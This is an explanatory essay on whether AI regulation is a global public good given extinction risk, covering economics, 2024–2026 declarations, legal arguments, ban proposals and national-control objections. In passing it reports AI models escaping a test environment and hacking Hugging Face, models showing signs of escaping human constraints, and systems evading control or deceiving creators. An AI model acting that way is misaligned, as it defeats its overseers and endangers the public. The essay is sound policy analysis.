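# Should AI regulation be treated as a global public good because AI might cause human extinction?

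## What it means to call AI regulation a global public good

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation means the laws, standards and agreements that govern how companies and governments build and use AI systems. Some scientists and political leaders think that advanced AI could end human life, and that every country would gain from preventing this whether or not it helped. Economists call such a benefit a global public good, and the question is whether governments should therefore supply and pay for AI regulation jointly. The dispute sharpened in 2026. In July, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software. On 21 September, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of Finland.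 It asked for mandatory testing and for work toward an international institution. The next day, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that such plans were a "globalist scheme". Roytburg (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that neither the United States nor China had backed the leaders' call. By contrast, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), from a meeting in Paris in November, says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

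### The risk and the technology

Extinction risk is the probability that a given cause kills all humans. The idea reached a wide public on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released its one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The signatories agreed on how much the risk matters, but the statement doesn't cover its probability, the rules that might reduce it or who should pay. Calling something a priority also doesn't make it a public good, since food is a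 priority for everybody but one person's meal doesn't feed anyone else.

Existential risk is a broader category than extinction risk. In an interview with the journal Global Policy, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as covering both extinction and a permanent, drastic loss of the potential for desirable development. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify, even if billions of people lived under it. The tyrants might prefer that outcome, so the claim that everyone gains from prevention is strongest for extinction, which would benefit nobody.

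A probability does not show how much a danger should count. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026), Benthall uses a standard formula from the study of hazards:

$$R = H \times E \times V$$

Here, risk (R) is the probability of a hazard (H) times the value of what it threatens (E) times how vulnerable that is to the hazard (V). For extinction, E can be as large as the value of every human life from some date onward, so R can be large even when H is small. Two people who agree on the probability can therefore disagree completely about how much prevention is worth.

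Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a rule about frontier AI applies to different models as newer ones are released. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, but since September 2026 it has also been used as a name for AI in general. Trump told the UN General Assembly that AI was now "officially called super intelligence", and *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reported that US documents would adopt the name. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) noted that the leaders who spoke after him kept using the old name. An American official who mentions superintelligence may therefore mean any AI, including an ordinary chatbot.

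On the usual accounts, AI might cause human extinction by three routes: loss of control, misuse and conflict. Loss of control means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways that people cannot correct. In July 2026 more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders warned that this could begin if companies automate AI research, which may happen soon, because capabilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. Misuse means people deliberately using AI to kill on a vast scale. The usual example is an engineered pandemic, one of the dangers named in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal that more than 300 prominent figures have supported. In conflict, states hand military decisions to machines, or race each other for an advantage in AI, and a crisis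 turns into a war that their leaders can no longer stop. A regulator would need different tools for each route. Tests and limits on developers address loss of control, restrictions on access address misuse, and only agreements between armed forces directly address conflict.

### Public goods

Economists classify goods by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is rival if one party's use leaves less of it for others, as with a loaf of bread. It is excludable if the supplier can keep people who have not paid from enjoying it, as a cinema can. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives international examples of all four combinations.

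| | Suppliers can shut others out | Suppliers cannot shut others out |
|---|---|---|
| **One party's use leaves less for others** | Private good: an oil reserve | Common good: fish in the ocean |
| **One party's use leaves no less for others** | Club good: a satellite network | Public good: a stable climate |

A good can move from one category to another. Broadcast television was close to a pure public good until encryption let companies charge for it.

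"Public good" has a narrower meaning in economics than in everyday use. The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026) uses the phrase in its everyday sense, to mean the welfare of the public. A hospital serves the public good in that sense, but economists class a hospital bed as a private good because it is rival and excludable, even if the state pays for it.

Markets supply too little of a public good, and Paul Samuelson gave the reason in mathematical form in "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure" (1954). One more unit of a public good benefits everybody at once. The efficient amount is therefore the one at which the benefits of a further unit, added up over all *n* parties, equal its cost:

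$$MB_1 + MB_2 + \dots + MB_n = MC$$

*MB* is each party's marginal benefit, the value to it of one more unit, and *MC* is the marginal cost of that unit. A party that acts alone counts only its own benefit, so it provides too little of the good.

A safety programme might cost $10 billion and be worth $1 billion to each of 100 countries. Together the countries would gain $100 billion, but any country that paid for the programme alone would lose $9 billion. A country that expected the others to pay would be better off contributing nothing. Benefiting in this way from a good that others supply is called free-riding. Companies have a similar incentive. A developer that delays a model for safety tests bears the cost itself, while most of the benefit goes to people who aren't its customers or shareholders. Blomquist and colleagues expect markets to provide too little AI safety for this reason.

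In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson argued that members of a group who share an interest will not necessarily act on it, and that large groups tend to do worse than small ones. He made an exception for "privileged" groups, in which one member gains enough to pay for the good alone. If the programme in the example were worth $12 billion to one of the 100 countries, that country would come out $2 billion ahead by paying the whole bill, and the other 99 could ride free. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that the great powers might play this role in AI safety, although each acting on its own could also feed a race between them. Much also depends on the supply rule, meaning whether contributions add up or the weakest one decides the result.

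Within a country, the government usually deals with free-riding by taxing everybody and punishing those who break the rules. *Global Public Goods* (1999), a volume that Inge Kaul, Isabelle Grunberg and Marc Stern edited for the UN Development Programme, extended the theory of public goods to those whose benefits reach across countries, population groups and generations. The suppliers of these goods are themselves governments, with no government above them. A treaty generally binds only the states that join it, and many treaties let them leave. Other countries can persuade, pay or penalise a country that rides free, but they cannot tax it.

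The shortfall is worse because future generations, who have the most to gain from preventing extinction, have no votes or money today. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), then a research centre at Oxford, applied this reasoning to existential risks in general and concluded that individual nations would tend to underinvest in reducing them. Its researchers added that small yearly probabilities accumulate. A yearly risk of one in a thousand becomes nearly one in ten over a century, but a government with a five-year term faces only about a one in 200 chance that the disaster will happen while it is in office.

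### Which good is the public one?

People in the AI debate have used the term "global public good" for several different things. Low extinction risk fits the definition best. Kenya's safety from extinction doesn't reduce Brazil's, and nobody could provide it to one country and withhold it from the other.

Safety research fits the definition of a public good less well. It is non-rival, since any number of developers can use the same method for detecting dangerous behaviour in a model. But its owner can keep it secret, and may have a motive to, because work on safety is often hard to separate from work that makes AI more capable. The term "AI safety" is used for both the research and the outcome. Scientists who met in Venice in 2024 called AI safety as a whole a global public good, in a statement published in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

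Shared rules are also non-rival, because one country can adopt a testing standard without leaving less of it for others. But the countries that write the rules can reserve some of the benefits for members, such as easier access to one another's markets, and those benefits are club goods.

Testing capacity is scarcer, since it consists largely of skilled people, computing power and access to the models. An evaluator who spends a month on one system cannot spend that month on another, and a company can refuse to let evaluators in. In a call published by the President of the Republic of Finland, leaders asked that countries in every region have access to "trusted evaluation", which amounts to asking governments to share a limited resource.

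The benefits of AI, such as better medicine or teaching, are another candidate for a global public good. However, companies sell access to their models, and governments can restrict exports of the technology. Blomquist and colleagues cite American moves toward such restrictions in January 2025 as a challenge to the idea that AI itself is a global public good. It can also be unclear which good the signatories of a single document had in mind. The Manhattan Declaration of September 2024, a ten-point text by researchers and officials, was meant to foster AI as a "global public good", according to GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a global public good*, but Blomquist and colleagues read it as a claim about scientific knowledge of AI.

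In the extinction argument, regulation matters as a means to the first of these goods, low extinction risk. In 1999, Kaul, Grunberg and Stern distinguished final public goods, which are outcomes such as peace, from intermediate ones, such as international regimes, which help produce them. Limits on emissions, for example, help produce a stable climate. An AI treaty that every country signs but none obeys therefore does not supply this good. Regulation can also fail through leakage, when a restricted activity moves to places without the restriction. But a law that one country passes for its own reasons supplies a global public good if it lowers the risk for everyone.

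### What "treating" it as one involves

Someone who wants AI regulation treated as a global public good may be making any of three claims. The first is that lower extinction risk is a non-rival and non-excludable benefit, so countries and companies acting separately will probably supply too little of it. This is a descriptive claim in economics, and whether it is true doesn't depend on what anyone decides to do about it.

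Calling AI regulation a global public good leaves open who should pay for it and who should act. Governments could divide the cost by wealth, by expected benefit, or by responsibility for the danger. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, leaned toward responsibility in an open letter of September 2026. He wrote that no country can govern AI alone, but that the few states hosting the leading companies have a particular duty to hold them to account (UN News, *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’*, 2026). Blomquist and colleagues have a related worry, that an appeal to collective responsibility could let the leading developers and their governments take on too little of it.

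The last is a proposal for institutions. The leaders' call of September asks UN member states to explore a body that could set standards, convene governments when AI crosses agreed thresholds of capability, and enable verification, which lets one party check that another is keeping an agreement. A person can accept the economics and still see no need for such a body. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against the race to superintelligence. In response to the UN debates, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, asked every country to enforce licences for AI systems, liability for companies and their executives, a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, and a ban from national markets for companies that fail basic safety requirements. National governments could adopt all of these measures without creating a new international organisation.

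The participants fall into three broad camps. Supporters of joint international regulation want states to govern AI together, as they have governed nuclear weapons and infectious diseases. Robinson and Üzümcü cite both precedents in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026). Supporters of national control, most prominently Trump, want each country to set its own rules and believe international oversight would slow growth or take away sovereignty. Those who refuse to put extinction first, such as Benthall, think more mundane harms are far more likely, and many of them want regulation to begin with those harms and the unequal power behind them.

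## The case for regulating AI jointly

Supporters of joint regulation start from the incentives of states and companies and end with a proposal about who should make the rules. Their argument has five steps:

1. If AI caused human extinction, people would die in every country, including those that had never built or used advanced AI.
2. Anyone who lowers that risk lowers it for everybody, and cannot withhold the protection from those who did not help.
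3. A state or company that acts cautiously bears the cost of its caution, such as delay, lost sales or a weaker army, but gains only part of the benefit.
4. States and companies that decide separately will therefore choose less caution than would be best for them all.
5. Governments should therefore supply caution jointly, by agreeing on rules and sharing the cost.

Few people dispute that extinction would affect everyone. The argument depends more on the claim about incentives, which the leading companies have partly conceded. On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council. Amodei said that managing the risks was "ultimately bigger than any one company", which is roughly the view an economist would expect from someone in his position. Both men promised to slow the release of new models if they saw a threat, and Altman added that OpenAI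 had slowed down on its own before. Yet both companies had released new models in the week since they first called on the industry to "pace the frontier", according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Those models may well have been safe, so the releases don't show that either company was reckless.

Acting jointly helps because each country can make its contribution conditional on the others'. Suppose again that a safety programme costs $10 billion and is worth $1 billion to each of 100 countries. No country would pay for it alone. If each promises $100 million on condition that the rest do too, each gains $900 million. A country might still prefer to stay out, since the other 99 could fund the programme for about $101 million each and still benefit. An agreement therefore needs some way to reward members or penalise outsiders, and the more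 detailed proposals include one.

### Beneficiaries who cannot pay

The best-known version of this argument is in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which described the reduction of existential risk as a global public good. Bostrom expected markets to supply too little of it because even a large nation would capture only a small part of the value. He also counted future generations among the beneficiaries. A single world government would end free-riding between countries, but it would still answer only to the living. Bostrom wrote that future people would gladly pay "astronomical sums" for a little more effort on their behalf, but they have no way to make the trade.

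His most conservative figure gives an idea of the gap. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, at least 10<sup>16</sup> more people could live normal lifespans. The roughly eight billion people alive today are fewer than one in a million of that total. On the same figure, cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth as much as saving 100 million lives:

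$$10^{16} \times 10^{-8} = 10^{8}$$

If Bostrom is right, even a treaty that every government signed and obeyed could provide too little safety, because those governments would represent only people alive now.

The five-step argument doesn't need the premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. Extinction would also kill everyone now alive, and the incentive to leave the cost of prevention to others exists even if one counts only the living. Many people reject the premise, as Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley note in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*. They also argue that a government that took it literally would impose extreme costs on living voters for minute reductions in risk, which no democracy would accept.

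One state with a space industry could defend the whole planet against asteroids, but giving up a dangerous line of research might require every state to join, since one defector could undo the benefit. Bostrom also worried that leaders could exploit speculative dangers to justify aggression, oppressive security agencies or limits on civil liberties, and he thought that badly designed attempts at prevention might raise the total risk. The case for joint regulation therefore also depends on governments agreeing to rules that work.

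### What the documents call the good

The phrase "global public good" spread in the AI debate largely through documents from 2024. The most detailed came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The third meeting, in Venice on 6–8 September 2024, included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the participants argued that states must recognise AI safety as a global public good because the risks of AI are global.

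That inference also requires that nobody can buy protection separately and that each party has a reason to leave the work to others. Sunburn occurs in every country, but preventing it is not a public good because each person can buy sunscreen. The scientists' proposals address both problems. The scientists suggested an international body that would bring together national AI safety authorities and ensure that every state adopted a minimum set of measures. States would register advanced models, require developers to disclose information about them, and set tripwires, which are danger signs chosen in advance that trigger a response. States could penalise free-riders by making access to their markets conditional on compliance.

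Developers of the most capable models would also have to submit a safety case, a reasoned demonstration that the system will not cross agreed red lines. According to Noema, the group had drawn those lines at an earlier meeting in Beijing. They rule out AI systems that replicate or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or enable people to build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. The scientists also wanted governments, companies and philanthropists to fund independent research. The funding target is a third of all AI research and development in the version of the statement that Noema printed, but only "a significant fraction" in the IDAIS document. Even the vaguer wording implies moving a very large amount of money from making AI more capable to making it safe.

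The Venice meeting had some standing in both East and West. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, said that many governments, including China's, had drawn on the group's statements for their policies, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Zhang was one of the organisers, so this is an insider's estimate of the group's influence.

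Several other groups used similar language at about the same time. The Manhattan Declaration of September 2024, whose full title refers to an "Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding" of AI, came from a group that Bengio and the sociologist Alondra Nelson gathered. The UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, the same month. In China, research groups including the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI produced a working report, *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*. Members of Concordia then worked with Blomquist, Siegel and others on the Oxford-led paper of March 2025. These documents differ on what the public good is.

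| Document | What the authors treat as the good | What they mainly want |
|---|---|---|
| Venice statement | AI safety | A body of national safety authorities, safety cases and research funds |
| Manhattan Declaration | AI itself, or scientific knowledge about it | Wider international participation in the science of AI |
| *Governing AI for Humanity* | Governance in the public interest and shared access to AI | A scientific panel, a policy dialogue and a fund for poorer countries |
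| *AI Safety as Global Public Goods* | AI safety, as several goods | International cooperation on safety |
| Oxford-led paper | AI safety, as both research and an outcome | Study of which parts fit the economics and who should supply them |
| China's action plan of July 2025 | AI itself | Wider access to AI, common rules and a new world organisation |

These differences affect policy. Governments should restrain developers if the good is safety and there is too little caution, but they should spread AI if the good is AI itself and poor countries have too little of it. The two aims can conflict. When a company releases a model for anyone to download, people in poor countries get a powerful tool for little money, but the company can no longer withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous.

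*Governing AI for Humanity* is closest to the second view, though it also discusses risk. It compares seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and finds that seven countries took part in all of them, while 118, mostly in the global South, took part in none. It treats joint regulation as partly a matter of who gets a say. If AI could kill everyone, even countries with no AI industry to regulate have a strong claim to help write the rules.

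### China's position

China's government uses the term "public good" more readily than any other leading AI power, but it normally applies the term to AI itself rather than to its regulation. In its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, it wrote that AI can be "an international public good that benefits humanity". Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the same time, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. China emphasizes access to AI, which appeals to developing countries and also suits China because its companies give away capable models.

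China also addressed safety in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which asked developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control and proposed testing systems according to their level of risk. In November 2026, an essay on the practical challenges of global AI governance in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It added that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

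An essay in *Qiushi* shows what the Party is willing to have its officials read, which is weaker evidence than a negotiating position. China did not join the leaders' call of September 2026 or the Paris declaration that November. Its record so far is consistent both with a government that takes the danger seriously and wants to help design the institution to deal with it, and with one that likes the phrase "public good" because it supports the spread of Chinese technology.

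### A legal duty to regulate

Some lawyers think states already have a legal duty to regulate AI, even without a new treaty. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) note that scientists disagree about the probability of extinction from AI but generally accept that it is above zero. The three lawyers then apply the precautionary principle, which holds that where harm could be serious and irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures. They treat this as a general principle of international law and argue that, combined with the right to life in human rights law, it obliges states to regulate AI now.

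This argument is attractive because it would make free-riding a breach of law. A state's duty to protect the right to life doesn't depend on whether its neighbours protect it, so a government could not excuse its own inaction by pointing to a rival's. But the reasoning has several weak points.

One difficulty is the precautionary principle's uncertain legal status. In a 1998 ruling on hormone-treated beef, the World Trade Organization's appeal judges declined to decide whether the principle had become part of general international law. In 2011 the judges who hear disputes about the deep seabed saw only a trend in that direction. They also thought that precaution applied where there were "plausible indications of potential risks". That test is stricter than requiring only a probability of harm above zero, a standard almost any new technology would meet. To pass the stricter test, Druzin and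 colleagues would need evidence about how AI systems behave, which the expert agreement they cite does not provide by itself.

The right to life also binds China and the United States, the two most important states, less firmly than it seems to. China has signed but never ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty that protects this right. The United States has ratified the covenant but denies that it applies outside American territory, and most of the people an American AI system could kill live elsewhere. A duty to prevent serious harm across borders might be a better foundation, since the International Court of Justice affirmed such a duty in its 2025 opinion on climate change. But the court can rule on a dispute between states only if they have consented to its jurisdiction.

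A duty to act would also leave governments free to choose how. A government could say that it had met its obligation with a testing law, a liability rule or a research budget. It could even argue that precaution favours faster development, if AI might help to prevent pandemics or other irreversible disasters. And one of the lawyers' premises, that existing regulation does not address extinction at all, is out of date. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists loss of control among the risks that developers should manage. The legal argument is better at showing that governments should have to justify doing nothing than at showing which rules they should adopt.

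### What governments have asked for

Governments themselves have mostly made political requests. The leaders' call of 21 September had 22 signatures, but they came from fewer than the "22 countries" cited in the announcement of Aguirre's response. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and so did the President of the European Commission. Later counts also differ because the text remained open for others to endorse.

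The list of signatories published by the President of the Republic of Finland includes the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore, and ministers from Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. None of the five permanent members of the Security Council was on the list at its launch. The leaders wrote of "serious risks to safety and security" and said that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control, but they did not mention extinction. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could sign the text for the sake of cybersecurity alone. That made it easier for governments to agree, but it also makes their signatures weak evidence of support for the extinction argument.

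UN Secretary-General António Guterres came closer to that argument. On 16 September he named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The other two were the climate crisis and growing inequality, so he was probably using "existential" more loosely than Bostrom does. Guterres also described a version of the free-riding problem, saying that voluntary pauses would not work if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied.

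In his speech to the General Assembly on 22 September, Guterres asked for the "responsible pacing" of AI development and for a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight. He wanted the leading AI countries to share information about emerging dangers and cooperate on testing. Moyo (2026) reported in *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate* that Guterres compared managing AI risk to how Cold War rivals managed nuclear weapons. Guterres did not say how fast AI should develop or who would decide. "Pacing" could mean anything from a delay of a few weeks before each release to a limit on how capable models may become.

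AI companies joined the discussion at the next day's Security Council meeting, where Altman asked for international standards, fast and accurate reports of incidents, and secure channels through which governments and companies could share them. Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the council's 15 members that they faced a threat "that none can contain alone", as BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported. The council has unusual power because its decisions can bind every UN member. But any of its five permanent members can veto them, and the United States, one of the five, had rejected global regulation the day before.

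The most specific promises came from Paris on 9 November, at a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted on the first day of the Paris Peace Forum. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, and four civil-society organisations. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omitted the Japanese developer Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. It also added verification to the earlier text's call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management.

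The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. The non-signatories included the two countries with the most advanced AI industries and two of the richest developers.

Those who did sign made three groups of commitments. They will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and create a public repository of testing methods. Developers will disclose what their models can do and any risks they know of, and install mechanisms to shut models down, including during training and internal use. Governments and companies will share information about serious incidents, and governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels. The signatories also acknowledged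 the danger that people could strip the safeguards from models whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download, but they made no specific commitment to prevent this.

### What binds and what does not

None of these documents creates a legal obligation. The leaders ask UN members only to "explore" an institution, which a government could do just by discussing the idea. The Paris signatories used firmer language but qualified it. Developers, for example, will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promised to comply strictly with the safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, so a company in a country with weak standards has promised little. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, complained that the declaration lacked teeth, and Stanciuc noted that it contains no shared limits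 on risk.

Most binding rules on AI are national or regional. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act applies to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU, so it can change how companies in California behave. The closest thing to a binding global agreement is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which is open to states from any region. The convention focuses on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, so it hardly addresses the danger that armed forces will race each other for advantage.

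Voluntary commitments can still help. If companies publish test results in the same format, outsiders can compare them more easily, and a government that has promised to share information about incidents will find it awkward to conceal one. A non-binding agreement may also become the draft of a binding one. Britain plans to bring international AI standards to the G20, the group of the largest economies, in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). But commitments without penalties do little to stop free-riding by companies and countries that don't join.

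That gap is the main reason many supporters want an international institution, although they disagree about its powers. The UN's scientific panel can assess evidence but cannot inspect a laboratory or stop a project. In June 2026 it warned that AI could do catastrophic damage, with or without people misusing it, according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. The UN advisory body recommended creating such a panel in 2024 but chose not to recommend a full agency. It thought states might later need one with powers of verification and enforcement.

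The Venice scientists would begin with a forum where national safety authorities agree on minimum measures, and would add verification over time. The September call also lists verification among its proposed institution's tasks. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested that superintelligence would eventually require a stronger body, something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites. Each of these institutions would depend on the consent of the states that host the leading developers.

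### The call for a ban

Some campaigners accept the whole argument for joint supply but think governments are trying to supply the wrong good. They want governments to ensure that nobody builds superintelligence, in the original sense of the word. If superintelligence would kill everyone, every country benefits from its absence, and none can be excluded from that benefit.

The Future of Life Institute gathered support for this position in October 2025 with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that people could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Hinton and Bengio signed, along with public figures as different as Prince Harry and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon.

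The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, turned the idea into a draft treaty the following month. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited how much computation anyone could use to train a model. The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require monitoring of those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Anyone who owned chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, a standard processor for AI, would have to keep them in facilities that inspectors could monitor. The treaty would also prohibit research that made superintelligence easier to build or the limits harder to verify, but people could keep using existing models.

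Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, and three co-authors proposed a similar sequence in *A Narrow Path* (2024). States would first prevent the development of superintelligence for 20 years and use the time to build stable international institutions. After the incidents of summer 2026, Miotti urged governments in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) to act instead of "waiting for another warning shot".

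People who hold this view think shared standards are too weak because they let a developer that meets them go on to build something more capable. Allowing this is reasonable for aircraft, where engineers understand why a design is safe. The Venice scientists admitted that nobody understands advanced AI that well, and that tests provide only a "coarse-grained" picture. A test before release may also come too late, since a system that can evade human control could do so inside the company that trained it. The Paris signatories extended their shutdown commitment to training and internal use, but only for operations "within their control", a condition that might not hold if they lost control of a system.

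Incident reporting makes aviation and medicine safer because people study each failure and correct its cause. Bostrom argued that this method fails for existential risks because nobody would survive to learn from the failure. Supporters of standards can answer that smaller failures usually come first, and that the hack of Hugging Face was one. Supporters of a ban would have to show that the first serious failure could cause human extinction.

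The usual reply to the campaigners is that a ban is much harder to agree on than a standard. The United States has refused even a non-binding call for testing, and a ban would be a much larger commitment. MIRI's researchers acknowledged that the political will for their treaty did not yet exist. They also expected its limits to become less effective as developers learned to do more with less computation. States might also be more tempted to cheat as others complied, because a state that believed it could control superintelligence would expect a decisive lead from building it alone.

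A ban would also give up benefits, possibly including cures and scientific discoveries that less capable AI could not produce. Its supporters reply that they would keep today's AI and that more limited systems can do much of this work. But MIRI's draft treaty would stop companies from training most new frontier models, including many that fall far short of superintelligence. Its limit on training is a twentieth of the roughly 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations that outside researchers estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. MIRI wants the limit this low because nobody knows exactly how much computation superintelligence would need.

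A permanent ban could itself cause an existential catastrophe, as Bostrom defines the term. He includes permanent stagnation, even if humanity survives in comfort, because people would never reach their full technological potential. The October 2025 statement avoids this problem by setting conditions for lifting the ban, but doesn't specify how anyone would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. Much of the disagreement between supporters of standards and supporters of a ban concerns the burden of proof. Under most proposals for standards, a developer may continue unless tests reveal a danger, whereas under a ban nobody may continue until scientists broadly agree that doing so is safe. A strict safety case falls between the two, because the developer would have to prove that each system is safe, and regulators would have to refuse permission if it could not.

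## The case for national control

All of these proposals need somebody with the power to tell a developer to stop. Supporters of national control want national governments to keep that power, and many want them to use it sparingly. Some doubt that AI could cause extinction. Others take the danger seriously but think a world regulator would increase it or create a new one.

### Restraint and rivals

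A country that slows down alone may lose its lead to one that doesn't. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead of Chinese ones and pause for a year to work on safety. By the end of the pause the Chinese companies are three months ahead. The pause has delayed the most advanced AI by nine months, and the United States has less influence over what anyone does with it.

This counts only against pausing alone, since a joint pause would leave the gap unchanged. Supporters of national control therefore also need to argue that rivals would cheat. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, is a good historical example. President Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people.

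The convention had no inspectors, so internationalists can draw the opposite lesson, that an agreement needs verification. How well verification would work for AI is unclear. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity, but a better training method would be easier to hide because it could be a few pages of text.

### The objection to a world regulator

UN bodies often give each country one vote. V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that rates political systems, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024, so autocracies could form a majority. Even a body with a narrow purpose can be abused. Interpol's constitution bars it from taking part in political matters, yet Russia and other states have used its wanted notices to pursue exiled critics. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 similarly accused Chinese companies of trying to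 shape technical standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

Some objectors worry more that a world authority could become tyrannical and nobody could replace it. Immanuel Kant wanted a federation of states to end war, but in 1795 he thought a single world power would be worse than war, because it would become a "soulless despotism". The economist Bryan Caplan updated the argument in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008). Totalitarian governments have often weakened because their subjects could see freer and richer countries abroad, and a world government would have no such neighbours. Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more. That number is little more than a hunch, but such an outcome would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. Someone could therefore oppose a world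 regulator because of existential risk, which is also why others want one.

An international agency strong enough to stop a determined state could threaten freedom, because it would need to know where the world's chips are and be able to act against a nuclear power. The chip limit in MIRI's draft treaty, for example, would apply to anyone with more than two ordinary AI servers. An agency that only publishes standards threatens nobody's freedom, but it couldn't stop such a state. The leaders who signed September's call for control of frontier AI did not ask for a world government, and a narrow mandate, an expiry date and a right to leave could limit a stronger agency's danger, although a right to leave would also make it easier to defy.

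National control has a similar problem. Americans can vote out a government that misuses its power over AI, but Kenyans can't, even though an AI accident in the United States could kill them too.

### What national governments can already do

National governments have courts, police and agencies that can act without waiting for a treaty. In September 2026 Trump wrote that his administration already had tremendous "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. Roytburg gives some evidence for this, noting that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that the administration had stalled the release of the company's Mythos model. Trump's post singled out Amodei days after he had published an essay asking companies to slow down, so the episode also illustrates how a government might use such power against a critic.

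Ordinary law also applies to AI. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, acted against DoNotPay, a company that had advertised a "robot lawyer". In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide proceed, partly on the theory that its chatbot was a defective product.

Having many regulators can also be safer than having one. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft two days before the American regulator that had certified it did. If a single world agency had certified the plane, there might have been no other authority able to disagree. The leading country's rules can still spread without a treaty, because foreign companies must meet them to sell there, and supporters expect a careful United States to set safe practice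 for others in this way.

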